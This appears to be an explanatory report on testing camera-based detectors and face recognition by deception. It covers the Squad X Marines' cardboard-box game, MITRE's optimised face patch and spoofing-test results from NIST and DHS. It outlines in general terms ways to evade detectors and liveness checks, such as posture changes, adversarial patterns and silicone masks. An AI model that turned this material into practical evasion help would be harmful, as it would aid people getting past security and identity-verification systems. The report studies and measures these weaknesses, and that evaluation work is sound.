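# Human red-teaming of machine vision with physical tricks, and the blind spots it finds

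## How a detector decides, and what it means to test one by deception

Machine vision is the use of software to interpret images from cameras and other sensors. Its most common tool is the object detector, a program that reports which objects of its known classes appear in an image or video, and usually where. Security firms use detectors to watch fences and station platforms, and carmakers use them to brake for pedestrians. Some people have reason to deceive these systems, so engineers, soldiers and researchers also test them by trying to deceive them.

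Testers try to deceive a detector in two main ways. In human physical red-teaming, people change the scene in front of the sensor with their bodies, objects, masks or clothing, or by staging a situation. In digital adversarial testing, an algorithm searches for changes to image data that cause the model to make mistakes. Testers use both methods to find blind spots. A blind spot is a describable set of conditions under which an otherwise reliable detector fails repeatedly, and it can occur even in the middle of the camera's view.

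### One frame through the system

A camera might overlook a strip of ground between two security fences, with software that should raise an alarm when a person enters the strip.

The camera turns light into a grid of pixel values, and no later stage can recover what the camera fails to record. An ordinary colour camera records little at night, so many sites add a thermal one. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that a result on colour images alone is weak evidence about a site that uses both. An attacker can also interfere with the sensor itself. *See No Evil* (2025) considers using sound to shake the sensor and blur the picture, and electromagnetic interference to add noise.

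The frame then goes to the model, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, which outputs a list of candidates. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes each candidate as a box with a position and size, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a probability for each class on the model's list. One person usually produces several overlapping candidates, and most detectors of the common convolutional type remove the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. Some attacks target this step by flooding the system with false boxes.

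Newer designs do without the clean-up. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns during training to give a single box per object. It also describes a problem with how earlier versions learned. The network shrinks each training picture to a coarse grid, and a very small object, such as a distant person, could end up with no grid point inside its box and so contribute nothing to training. The developers say the new version always includes such objects in training.

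The system then applies a confidence threshold, the score above which a guess counts as a detection. If the operator has set it at 0.5 and a crawling person scores 0.42, the system reports nothing, even though the model has put a box in the right place. A trick can therefore work by pushing the score below the threshold, without making the person invisible to the model.

A tracker then links boxes from frame to frame by predicting where each object will be next and matching new boxes to the predictions. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) used settings recommended by earlier work on tracking. At 30 frames a second, the tracker starts a track only after 6 frames of steady detection and drops it only after 60 frames without a match, so a miss in one frame has almost no effect on the track. If a trick defeats the detector in 98% of frames, and the failures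 are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. If it defeats the detector in 90% of frames, the chance is about 0.2%.

With physical tricks, though, misses are probably not independent from frame to frame. A person under a cover looks much the same in one frame as in the next, so the misses should come in runs, and it takes a long run to defeat a tracker. The timing of the trick also matters. A tester who enters the view already disguised has to keep a track from starting, while one who hides halfway across has to stay undetected until the tracker drops an existing track. A trial of one is therefore poor evidence about the other.

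An attack can also target the tracker. Jia and colleagues wrote one that shifts an object's box slightly so that the tracker follows a false course. Earlier attacks had tried to erase the box. On 20 driving clips, the new attack succeeded nearly every time when it altered three consecutive frames. Attacks that did not target the tracker succeeded at most 25% of the time.

The alarm rule comes last. *The i-LIDS User Guide* (Home Office, 2011), which documents a British government benchmark for video analytics, counts any person between the fences as an alarm event, but a parked car only once it has stood in a no-parking zone for more than sixty seconds. A car that stops for fifty seconds therefore causes no alarm, even if the detector draws every box correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for such systems (IEC, 2026) classifies recognising an object and its movements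 as a core capability, and recognising a situation such as loitering as a complex one.

### Counting the errors

To score a detector, a tester needs a rule for when a box is right. The usual one is intersection over union, the area shared by the detector's box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) gives 0.5 as the typical cut-off. This is fairly forgiving, since a box of the correct size shifted sideways by a third of its width scores exactly 0.5.

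Suppose 100 people appear in a set of test images. The detector finds 90 of them and also draws 5 boxes where there is no person.

- Miss rate, the share of people present that the detector does not report: 10 of 100, or 10%. Its complement, 90%, is recall.
- False alarms, reports of an object that is not there: 5.
- Precision, the share of reported boxes that are right: 90 of 95, or about 95%.

The false alarms are left as a count because a percentage would require the total number of empty places where the detector rightly drew no box, and an image has no such total. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) rules out the familiar ROC curve for detectors for the same reason. Testers usually give false alarms per image or per hour.

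All of these figures are for one threshold. At a lower threshold, the same detector might find 95 people and draw 40 false boxes, which would halve the miss rate to 5% and reduce precision to about 70%. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) describes this trade-off as the general pattern. Average precision summarizes it as the area under the curve of precision against recall at every threshold, and mean average precision (mAP) averages that area over the object classes. Jocher and colleagues report 40.9 to 57.5 mAP for the five sizes of their detector on COCO, a standard collection of labelled everyday photographs. Because mAP averages over thresholds and classes, and on COCO over stricter overlap rules as well, these scores do not mean that the detector finds about half of the objects.

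How much a miss should count relative to a false alarm depends on how the system is used. The Home Office combines recall *r* and precision *p* in one score, (α + 1)*rp* / (*r* + α*p*), where a larger α gives recall more weight. For the fenced strip, it sets α at 0.65 when a guard must answer each alarm and at 75 when the alarm only starts a recording for later review. If the 90% recall and 95% precision above were results for alarms, the system would score 0.93 for alerting a guard and 0.90 for starting a recording, because the recording score depends almost entirely on misses.

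None of these averages shows which ten people the detector missed. The misses may be scattered at random. Or the test images may contain exactly ten people lying down, all of whom the detector missed, while it found everyone standing upright. The miss rate is 10% in both cases, but in the second it is 100% for people lying down. That is a blind spot, and someone who knows about it can get past the camera by lying down.

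### Testing that adapts

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines red-teaming as testing a system's safety and security by "methodically probing it as an adversary would", but acknowledges that the term is still fuzzy when applied to AI. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, defined it more loosely as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2025), which would cover almost any careful test. For cameras, a narrower definition is more useful: the tester chooses inputs to cause failure and adjusts each attempt based on how the system responded to the last one.

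The Home Office benchmark shows why the second half is needed. It is an ordinary accuracy test with some hard cases, though it resembles red-teaming because its footage includes actors who approach the fence at a crawl, in a crouching run or in a log roll. The actors were filmed before any of the products under test had processed the footage, so they could not try something else if a product detected them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a similar problem in the testing of generative AI, where automated red-teaming blurs into benchmarking. A test that used the same fixed set of masks or printed patterns on every product would also be an accuracy test.

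Adaptation also changes how to interpret an attack success rate. Suppose a tester tries seven disguises that fail, then finds an eighth that works and repeats it twenty times, succeeding every time. The 100% success rate for that disguise is good evidence of a blind spot, but it is no evidence of how often the camera misses ordinary passers-by, because the tester was searching for a failure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats red-teaming as one part of test and evaluation, and recommends pairing it with ordinary testing.

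An attack success rate can also mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of video frames in which the deception works. The Home Office gives a system ten seconds to raise an alarm after an event begins, which is 250 frames of its footage. If a system misses a crawling figure in 240 of those frames but detects it in the other ten and raises the alarm in time, the deception worked in 96% of the frames, but the attempt failed. The non-profit research organisation MITRE argues more broadly, in *Creating an AI Red Team to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, that much of the evidence about threats to AI rests on academic metrics that are not always relevant in operation.

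### Who invents the trick, and where it enters

Deception tests differ in who invents the trick and where it enters. The inventor can be a person or an optimiser (an algorithm that adjusts something step by step to raise the model's error), and the trick can enter through the scene or the image data. That makes four combinations, so a test can be both human and digital, although people often contrast the two as opposites.

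A person can invent a trick and carry it out in front of the camera, as US Marines did when they hid under a cardboard box to approach an experimental detector. This does not require training in attack methods. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that, for AI systems in general, members of the public can expose failures that expert red-teamers do not anticipate.

In purely digital adversarial testing, an optimiser alters the image data itself. Wu and colleagues did this in a driving simulator with two older detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. Their algorithm added a faint disturbance to each frame and adjusted it to produce as many false boxes as possible. With YOLOv3, a standard tracking score, which combines how well a system finds objects with how consistently it keeps them apart, fell from between 53% and 56% to between 15% and 17%. In the worst case the system made nearly nine errors for every real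 object. A single disturbance reused on all frames did less harm, partly because most of its false boxes were labelled "bird" or "chair", classes that driving systems often discard.

An attacker can also put a computer-optimised print, patch or texture into the scene itself, by wearing it or fixing it to an object. This is called an adversarial pattern. Dela Cruz and colleagues trace how attacks on person detectors moved from conspicuous printed patches to T-shirts and whole garments.

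The last case is a person who alters image data by hand. A tester might open a recorded frame in a photo editor, paste a hedge over a pedestrian's legs and run the detector again. This takes little effort and lets the tester check a hunch before anyone goes outdoors. An intruder could make little use of it, because altering a live camera's data requires getting between the sensor and the model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists one such attack, which intercepts the camera's data before the operating system processes it.

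A printed pattern doesn't fit the usual contrast between physical tricks that people devise and digital ones that they don't, because it is physical but no person devised it. Comparing it with a cardboard box tests whether it matters that a person devised the trick, since both are physical, while comparing it with the same pattern in an image file tests whether it matters that the trick is physical. Comparing a cardboard box with a disturbance in the pixels changes both factors at once, so the result can't be attributed to either one.

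Access to the model usually differs as well. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box assumptions are very strong, and researchers make them to test a system against the worst case. *Safety in Embodied AI* divides both white-box and black-box attacks into digital and physical ones, so access and channel are separate distinctions, though in practice they tend to go together. A person improvising in front of a camera normally works black-box, while Wu and colleagues' image-specific attack needed the model's gradients, which describe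 how each pixel affects the output.

### Five kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence about physical tricks support different conclusions. An exercise report describes, often second-hand, what people tried against a system and what happened. It can establish that a failure occurred, but it rarely records how many other attempts were made.

A standardised test applies the same procedure and definitions of error to every product, so products can be compared on the tricks it includes. Face recognition has such tests for spoofing, with separate error rates for attacks accepted (APCER) and genuine users flagged (BPCER). The Home Office stopped distributing its test footage for video analytics in November 2014, but the company BRE continued to offer evaluations, according to the government's page *Imagery library for intelligent detection systems*. The current international standard, IEC's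 *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), includes tests for intrusion, line crossing and loitering.

In a staged trial, testers run a complete system, such as a car or a checkpoint scanner, against dummies, volunteers or props in a controlled place. They know what was present, so they can state a miss rate, though usually from a small number of runs. In a laboratory experiment, researchers forgo the complete system so they can vary one thing at a time, such as posture or background, which makes these experiments the best source on causes. Observation of systems in use shows what people do to cameras when they have something to gain, but successful deceptions are hard to count because one that works completely triggers no alarm and often goes unrecorded.

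## Reports from exercises in which people improvised

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called Squad X that gave small infantry units robots and sensors to scout the ground around them. The programme included software to recognise people approaching a squad in a city. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh day Phil Root, the Army officer who managed the programme, wanted to try a game in which any Marine who reached the robot and touched it undetected would win.

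All eight Marines who took part beat the camera. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the fullest press account, describes what five of them did. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached. The press accounts don't describe what the other three did.

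Somersaulting 300 metres would take over three minutes even at the pace of a brisk walk, or about 6,000 frames of video at 30 frames a second. A few unlucky misses can't explain a failure that long. If the system was working, and the two Marines were within its range for a good part of the way, it must have missed a tumbling person almost continuously, which would be a blind spot.

It is hard to establish whether the system was working that day. The simplest check would have been for another Marine to walk up to the robot normally and set it off, but the accounts don't mention anyone doing so. Task & Purpose reports that the software could recognise a person walking, but gives no figure for how reliably. It is also unclear whether the Marines could see what the robot was detecting and adjust their approach, as an adaptive tester would, though after six days in front of it they may well have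 had some idea.

"Eight out of eight" is also a count of Marines, not attempts. The two under the box approached together, so there were at most seven attempts, and at most six if the somersaulters also went together. Even eight successes in eight independent attempts would leave the true success rate quite uncertain.

The game did produce ideas to test. The Home Office's scripted footage already included a log roll, but a specialist listing ways to approach a camera would be unlikely to think of somersaulting the length of three football pitches or carrying a tree. Researchers can now test each idea in a proper trial, with ordinary walkers for comparison and enough repetitions to estimate a detection rate.

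### Where the Squad X story comes from

Root told the story to Paul Scharre, an Army veteran and former Pentagon policy analyst, who included it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), his book on AI and military power. According to Futurism, a defence editor at The Economist posted excerpts on Twitter the month before publication, and news sites picked up the story. The many articles about the box all go back to Root's recollection, so they don't corroborate one another.

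Root was well placed to know what happened because he ran the programme, and he had little obvious reason to invent a story that makes its software look bad. But he was telling an entertaining story from memory, and some details have changed in the retelling. Business Insider reported that the Marines devised the game themselves, while Root's own words suggest that he set it. The same article puts the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, which, if correct, suggests that the Marines had to cross open ground. Task & Purpose's headline called the robot a security camera.

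DARPA's public accounts of Squad X don't settle these points. In DARPA's (2018) report on the programme's first experiment, Root emphasised how well the squad stayed in communication. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes field tests in early 2019 at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in California. Squads moved between desert and mock city blocks while ground and air robots scouted with cameras, ground radar and electronic surveillance tools, some of them simulated.

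It is unclear whether the game took place there. Root, Marines, robots and city streets appear in both accounts, but the 2019 page doesn't mention a game, and Squad X held several experiments, with another planned for that autumn. No public test report of the game has come to light, nor has its date, the type of sensor or the name of the model, though a defence archive may hold them.

The most important detail missing from the account is which sensors the robot had. A cardboard box can hide a person from a colour camera, but a radar may still detect it as a moving object. If the robot had only a camera, the box may have worked because it left little of the person visible. If it also had radar, the system may have detected the box but failed to treat it as a threat. Scharre attributes the failure to distribution shift, meaning that the model was trained on people walking and then had to detect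 people doing something else. That explanation fits the somersaults better than the box, which would have hidden most of the person regardless of how the model was trained.

Scharre also told Task & Purpose that AI was advancing quickly and that the result did not indicate its capabilities in 2023. That caution applies even more now. The game is not evidence that a current detector would miss a somersaulting Marine, but it is a good reason to test whether one would.

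### Costumes in a cashierless shop

Improvised tricks also fail. In 2017 Amazon was preparing to open Amazon Go, a shop in Seattle where customers scan an app at the entrance, take what they want and leave. Cameras and shelf sensors track who has taken what. The Daily Herald's *Amazon's cashierless store is almost ready for prime time*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says that three employees tried to fool the system by dressing as Pikachu, the bright yellow Pokémon, and picking up sandwiches, drinks and snacks. The system identified them correctly and charged them.

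The evidence for this success is weaker than for the Marines'. Bloomberg attributed the account to one unnamed "person familiar with the situation", whereas Root at least gave his name. Bloomberg's report describes a single visit and gives no count of the items taken or of any other disguises employees tried.

It is also unclear how hard the test was. Customers identify themselves at the door, so the system probably didn't need to recognise a face inside a costume. It had to track three people who looked much alike and notice which of them reached for a sandwich. That is difficult, but it is a different task from detecting someone who is trying not to look like a person. A bright yellow figure standing at a shelf may be easy to detect.

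Some retellings claimed more than the stunt showed. Reisinger (2017), in *Not Even Pokemon Costumes Can Fool Amazon's Cashier-Free Store*, wrote that such shops could catch thieves in costume, although the three employees were apparently shopping on their own accounts. Gizmodo was more sceptical and wrote that the stunt sounded misleading.

Business Insider's *Amazon tried to fool the tech in its new cashier-less store* adds that the shop's system struggled with families. They weren't trying to deceive it, yet they apparently gave it more trouble than three people dressed as Pikachu. A tester who tried only costumes would have missed this problem, which was going to affect paying customers. Passing an improvised test therefore shows that one trick failed, but the system may still have a blind spot in a more ordinary situation.

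### Which exercises people hear about

Suppose twenty teams try to get past a detector and only two succeed, both in ways that make a good story. If only those two teams talk about it, the public hears of two attempts and two successes, so a 10% success rate looks like 100% even if both accounts are true.

Amusing failures are probably reported more widely than successes, but several outlets repeated the Pikachu story, which had the appeal of costumes, even though the system worked. Dull exercises may be the most likely to go unreported, and in most of those the detector presumably worked.

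In AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*, an interview from the final year of Squad X, Root described one of the programme's experiments, in which AI mounted on drones tried to identify Marines wearing different camouflage uniforms in different surroundings. The results were evidently mixed, with some uniforms working well in some places. This sounds like a better scientific test than the game with the robot, since it varied both the clothing and the background, but Root gave no figures. He brought it up to argue that the armed forces should keep the data they collect and use it to train military AI, and he didn't mention the game with the robot.

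Formal catalogues can also leave out failed attacks. *Case Studies Page*, from an early version of the catalogue that became MITRE's ATLAS, collects eleven incidents and exercises involving machine learning. Contributors are asked to submit attacks that exploited at least one vulnerability in a production, commercial system, so a red team whose attacks all failed would have nothing to submit. All eleven cases describe something that worked or went wrong, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed.

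In one of the eleven, MITRE's own AI red team attacked a commercial face identification service. The team used a valid account to find out which identities the service could recognise, then built a substitute model from open-source data. It optimised a patch on the substitute to make the service mistake one person for another, averaging over many simulated views so that the patch would still work when its appearance changed. The service then made the intended mistake. PromptRiskDB, a third-party database, dates the exercise to 2020.

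People planned this operation, but an optimiser designed the patch, so it belongs with adversarial patterns rather than with improvisation in the Marines' sense. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* puts printed adversarial patterns in the same category as disguises, decoys, and lights and lasers aimed at the sensor. A count of attacks in that category would therefore not show whether people or software produced the better ideas.

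The case study does not make clear whether anyone wore the patch in front of a live camera. It calls the attack physical, but also says that the team delivered it through the service's programming interface by including the patch in the "input stream". That could mean live video of someone wearing a printed patch, uploaded photographs of a printed patch, or images with the patch added by software. Only the live video would test the whole path from a person in the scene to the service's answer.

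Neither the original case study nor PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a copy of a later version, gives the number of attempts or a success rate. The original lists its source as "None". The exercise therefore shows that at least one commercial service was vulnerable, if the attacking team's account is accurate. MITRE itself has argued that an AI red team should base its recommendations on quantitative evidence.

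### Keeping the failures

In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) asked six product designers to imagine things a person could wear to avoid recognition. The researchers did not discuss with them what the software could or couldn't do. The designers came up with 120 ideas in two hours. After merging similar ideas, the researchers took 50 to the laboratory and tested them on themselves with open-source face recognition software.

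Nineteen of the 50 ideas that survived the first selection defeated every combination of camera and model the researchers used. Because the other 31 were also recorded, it is possible to calculate a success rate, which is 38%. The figure is approximate because a pandemic lockdown made a few ideas impossible to build and the researchers sometimes tested only part of a concept. It measures the share of ideas that worked, not how often a single disguise would work if many people wore it.

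Some of the disguises could be switched on and off, which gave the researchers a kind of check missing from accounts of the Squad X game. When a disguise worked, the software recognised the wearer while it was off but not while it was on. A faulty camera or a badly configured model is therefore much less likely to have caused the failure.

The team then simplified several successful ideas so that volunteers could wear them comfortably and safely. Petrelli and colleagues write that, in hindsight, this drastically compromised the disguises' effectiveness. A demonstration that a trick works may therefore apply only to a fairly narrow version of it. The same may be true of the Marines' box, which worked once for two people in one place. Nobody has reported whether a smaller box or a different approach would have worked as well.

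### Defence programmes that try to measure

More recent military exercises have been more formal, but public reports of them are not always more informative. In late 2023 the United States, Britain and Australia tested robotic ground vehicles at Cultana, a training area in South Australia. Cooper (2024) reports in *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* that Australian scientists simulated attacks involving electronic warfare, navigation systems and electro-optical systems, a category that includes cameras. A Pentagon official described this as "rigorous red teaming". The article gives no results, so it doesn't show how well the vehicles withstood the attacks.

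DARPA's current effort is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, or SABER. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) argues that most demonstrations of attacks on AI have been in laboratories, where researchers control the data and have access to the model. On the programme's page, DARPA makes the stronger claim that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The Squad X game, in which Marines walked up to DARPA's robot and touched it, does not contradict this, because DARPA is referring to attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial patches, and the game was a field exercise with an experimental system.

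*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to prospective contractors, describes two planned exercises that address several weaknesses of the anecdotes. In the first, a red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle, and in the second it tries to make a drone fail its mission. The team can combine physical tricks with computed attacks, hacking and electronic warfare. Each exercise lasts nine months and has four experiments, the first of which sets a baseline for the red team.

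Bastian scores the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 / (θ₁*P* + θ₂*T* + θ₃*C*)

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalised scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. A lower *P* means a more damaging attack and gives a higher score. The targets are for *R* to rise above its baseline by 10%, 20% and 40% in successive experiments.

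This formula would favour a quick, cheap trick such as a cardboard box, even if it barely slowed the vehicle. Suppose the weights are equal and the vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour. An elaborate attack that halves its speed, with *T* at 0.6 and *C* at 0.4, scores 2. A trick that only slows the vehicle to 18 kilometres an hour, but takes almost no time or money (0.05 for each), scores 3. Time and money are sensible things to measure, since an enemy will care about them too, but a rising score could mean that attacks are getting quicker or cheaper while the vehicle copes just as well as before. Outsiders could tell only if DARPA published *P* separately.

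The performance measures also give little information about what the cameras missed. A vehicle may slow down when its software reports an obstacle that isn't there, but it may keep going at full speed until it hits a real one that the software overlooked. Average speed would therefore reflect the false alarm more readily than the miss. For the drone, Bastian's table divides the mission failure rate by the normal success rate. Taken literally, this would lower the red team's score when its attacks worked better, so the intended numerator is presumably the success rate under attack.

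DARPA is still looking for surprises. In answers to prospective contractors, DARPA (2025) called the ability to create novel and diverse attacks "a heavy focus" and said repeatability would be important too. The results, like the Marines' eight out of eight, will therefore come from attacks that people picked because they expected them to work.

SABER is still at an early stage. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice, records a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a four-month planning stage before the vehicle exercise. If planning began with the BAE award, the vehicle exercise would run from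 about June 2026 to the end of February 2027, and the drone exercise would follow.

No results had surfaced by early October 2026. Some may never do so, because Bastian's plan is to classify part of the work. Classification would filter the results differently from press coverage, because the armed forces have good reason to withhold a weakness that an enemy could still exploit, but much less reason to withhold a funny story about software they no longer use.

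## Standardised spoofing tests of face recognition

Testers of face recognition present photographs, screens and masks to cameras under an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, and count how often each kind of fake gets through. They also record the attempts that fail. People seldom do this in improvised exercises, which therefore yield few usable success rates.

Much of the demand for spoofing tests comes from banks and government agencies that let people prove their identity at home with a selfie. Software compares the selfie with the photograph on an identity document, but no clerk is there to notice if the applicant holds up a picture of someone else. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) point out in the NIST report *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* that an unsupervised attacker can alter the face in front of the camera however they like.

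In a presentation attack, a person shows a biometric sensor a photograph, screen, mask or disguise to pass as someone else or avoid recognition. Presentation attack detection (PAD), which vendors usually sell as liveness detection, is software that tries to catch this. An impostor in a mask has to get past both PAD and the software that compares faces, so a PAD failure alone does not mean the fraud succeeds.

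### How the standard counts errors

The current edition of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets out methods for testing presentation attack detection (PAD) systems and reporting the results, and classifies known attacks. It leaves the choice of countermeasure to the manufacturer.

Testers sort presentation attacks into types called attack species, such as printed photographs and silicone masks. A system can be good at detecting one species and poor at detecting another because the cues differ. A printed photograph is flat and has edges, while a silicone mask has the depth of a head and moves with the wearer.

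Attackers also have different aims. In impersonation, the attacker wants the system to accept them as a specific other person, perhaps to get into that person's bank account. In evasion, the attacker wants the system not to recognise them, perhaps because they are on a watchlist. A photograph of someone else can serve both aims, but a surgical mask is useful only for evasion.

The standard has two main error rates:

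- APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) = attacks of one species accepted as genuine / all attacks of that species
- BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) = genuine presentations flagged as attacks / all genuine presentations

APCER is the proportion of attacks that a system misses, and BPCER is the proportion of genuine attempts that it wrongly flags as attacks. Users who are wrongly flagged have to try again or wait for someone to review their case. In the NIST evaluation, each algorithm scored every image from −1 (certainly genuine) to 1 (certainly an attack), and a score at or above a threshold counted as a detected attack. Raising the threshold flags fewer genuine users but misses more attacks. Ngan and colleagues suggest that an automatic border gate, which handles large numbers of mostly honest travellers, would normally keep BPCER low, while a bank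 protecting its accounts might prioritise a low APCER.

Reporting APCER by species can change the verdict on a product. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attacks: 600 with printed photographs, 350 with a face on a tablet, 40 with paper masks and 10 with silicone masks. The system stops everything except the silicone masks. Pooled over all attacks, the APCER is 1%. By species, it is 100% for silicone masks and 0% for the other three. An attacker who learns this will use a silicone mask every time, so the pooled rate is a poor measure of the risk. It also depends on how many attacks of each species the tester makes. Another 1,000 printed photographs, all stopped, would halve the pooled rate without any change to the software.

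Testers also group species by the effort they take. The US Department of Homeland Security uses three classes. Paravision (2026), a vendor that took part in one of the department's trials, describes them as cheap printouts and screen replays (class A), masks and cut-out photographs (class B), and attacks that need special equipment or more money (class C). The testing laboratory iBeta has its own three levels. According to Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta*, the ISO/IEC standard defines neither levels nor pass marks. If so, a buyer can learn from the label "compliant with ISO/IEC 30107-3" how a laboratory ran the test, but not how hard the attacks were or how many errors were acceptable.

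### Certification by a laboratory

A manufacturer that wants a certificate pays a laboratory to attack its product. Results from one such laboratory, iBeta, usually reach the public as a short letter. One letter, by iBeta's director of biometrics (Borgstrom, 2025), reports on a Level 2 test of a face recognition device made by Iris ID. iBeta ran the test between 24 November and 30 December 2025.

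Volunteers supplied high-quality images of their faces, from which the testers made the fakes. This gave the testers an advantage over a thief who has only somebody's holiday photographs. For each species of fake, the testers had 24 hours to make 150 attacks and 50 genuine presentations, alternating one genuine presentation with three attacks. The device displayed "Live", "Fake" or "Undecided", and only "Live" counted as a success for the attacker.

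iBeta tried five species, for a total of 750 attacks, and none succeeded. Pooling does no harm here, since a pooled rate of zero means zero for every species, though even 750 failures in a row cannot rule out a low success rate. But the letter doesn't name the five species, so a reader can't tell which attacks the device resisted.

The letter also leaves out the BPCER, which is in a final report for the customer. This omission matters because a device that returned "Undecided" for everyone would also have an APCER of 0%. Paravision puts iBeta's usual limit for BPCER at 15%, which would allow a certified product to reject about one genuine user in seven. Paravision has an interest in promoting the government trial in which it did well, but a published BPCER would show how often any given product rejected genuine users in testing.

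### NIST's tests on recorded images

Between January and February 2023, 45 developers submitted 82 algorithms to NIST's evaluation. All were passive, meaning that they judged an existing image or video without asking the person to do anything. Ngan and colleagues ran them on images that NIST kept secret, about 20,000 of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. All 82 tried to detect impersonation, and 27 also tried to detect evasion.

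The attacks fell into nine types, and NIST named only three of them. It withheld the other names to discourage developers from tuning their software to the test. After seeing the results, NIST disclosed the types that several developers could detect well.

For each type, the table gives the APCER of the best algorithm on still images, with thresholds set so that each algorithm flagged 1% of genuine images. A dash means NIST did not use the type to test for impersonation.

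| Attack type | Impersonation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (undisclosed) | 7% | 13% |
| 2 (undisclosed) | – | 12% |
| 3: flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 62% |
| 5 (undisclosed) | – | 0% |
| 6: protective face mask | – | 0% |
| 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 14% |
| 8: printed photograph or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| 8, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| 9 (undisclosed) | – | 5.2% |

No single algorithm achieved all these figures. The one that caught every type 5 evasion attack missed 57% of the silicone masks.

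Type 4 attacks were the hardest to detect. Even the best algorithm missed 62% of those used for evasion. Lowering the threshold would have caught more, but when set to miss only 1% of type 4 attacks, the algorithm with the fewest false alarms still flagged 19% of genuine faces.

Fewer algorithms attempted to detect evasion, but this explains only part of the difference between the two columns. On the same 619 type 4 images, the best algorithm missed 13% when looking for impersonation and 63% when looking for evasion. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers aimed the two functions at different kinds of attack. A good score for impersonation is therefore weak evidence that a product will stop people hiding their identity.

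In the ordinary images of type 8, the edge of the paper or tablet is usually visible, along with the attacker's hands. When NIST used zoomed images without these clues, error rates rose for every algorithm. One algorithm went from missing none of the attacks to missing 2.8%, and the lowest error rate for evasion rose from 0.9% to 6%. Some of the software had evidently learned to detect a person holding something as well as, or instead of, the signs of a reproduced face, so close-ups are a likely blind spot.

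NIST named only the attack types that several developers detected well, so nearly all of the most dangerous attacks are among those it left unnamed. A bank can learn that some attack defeats the best algorithm more than half the time, but not which attack to train its staff to look for. Publishing the names, however, would have told attackers what to try. All nine types were already in public documents, so a determined attacker could have found them anyway, but without knowing which worked best.

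Recorded images let NIST give every algorithm the same test and repeat it, but they leave out the camera and its user. NIST also chose each threshold using the genuine images in the evaluation, so that 1% of them would be misclassified as attacks (a BPCER of 1%). A company selling a product has to set the threshold in advance, for users and phones it hasn't seen.

### Trials with live volunteers

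Later US government trials again tested systems with live people in front of the camera. The Department of Homeland Security ran the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) in 2024 and the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) in 2025 at its Maryland Test Facility, with NIST among the partners for both. The trials covered passive systems and active ones, which ask the user to do something in real time, such as blink or turn their head. To fool an active system, an attacker has to imitate the response as well as the face.

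Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* gives the results for six active and 15 passive systems. The 2024 trial involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One commercial system missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, the cheapest fakes, although the median system missed only 2%. NIST's best algorithms had caught all the impersonation attacks of this sort a year earlier, so it was possible to detect them.

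The active systems rejected genuine users more often than the passive ones. The median active system accepted 85% of them and the worst 41%, while the median passive system made no errors. Active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over, perhaps because some older users find it harder to follow instructions on a phone. An average BPCER can therefore mislead in the same way as a pooled APCER, by hiding a group for whom the system works badly.

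Results also varied by phone. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, one passive system that stopped every attack met the trial's 3% BPCER limit on both Android phones but exceeded it on an iPhone 14.

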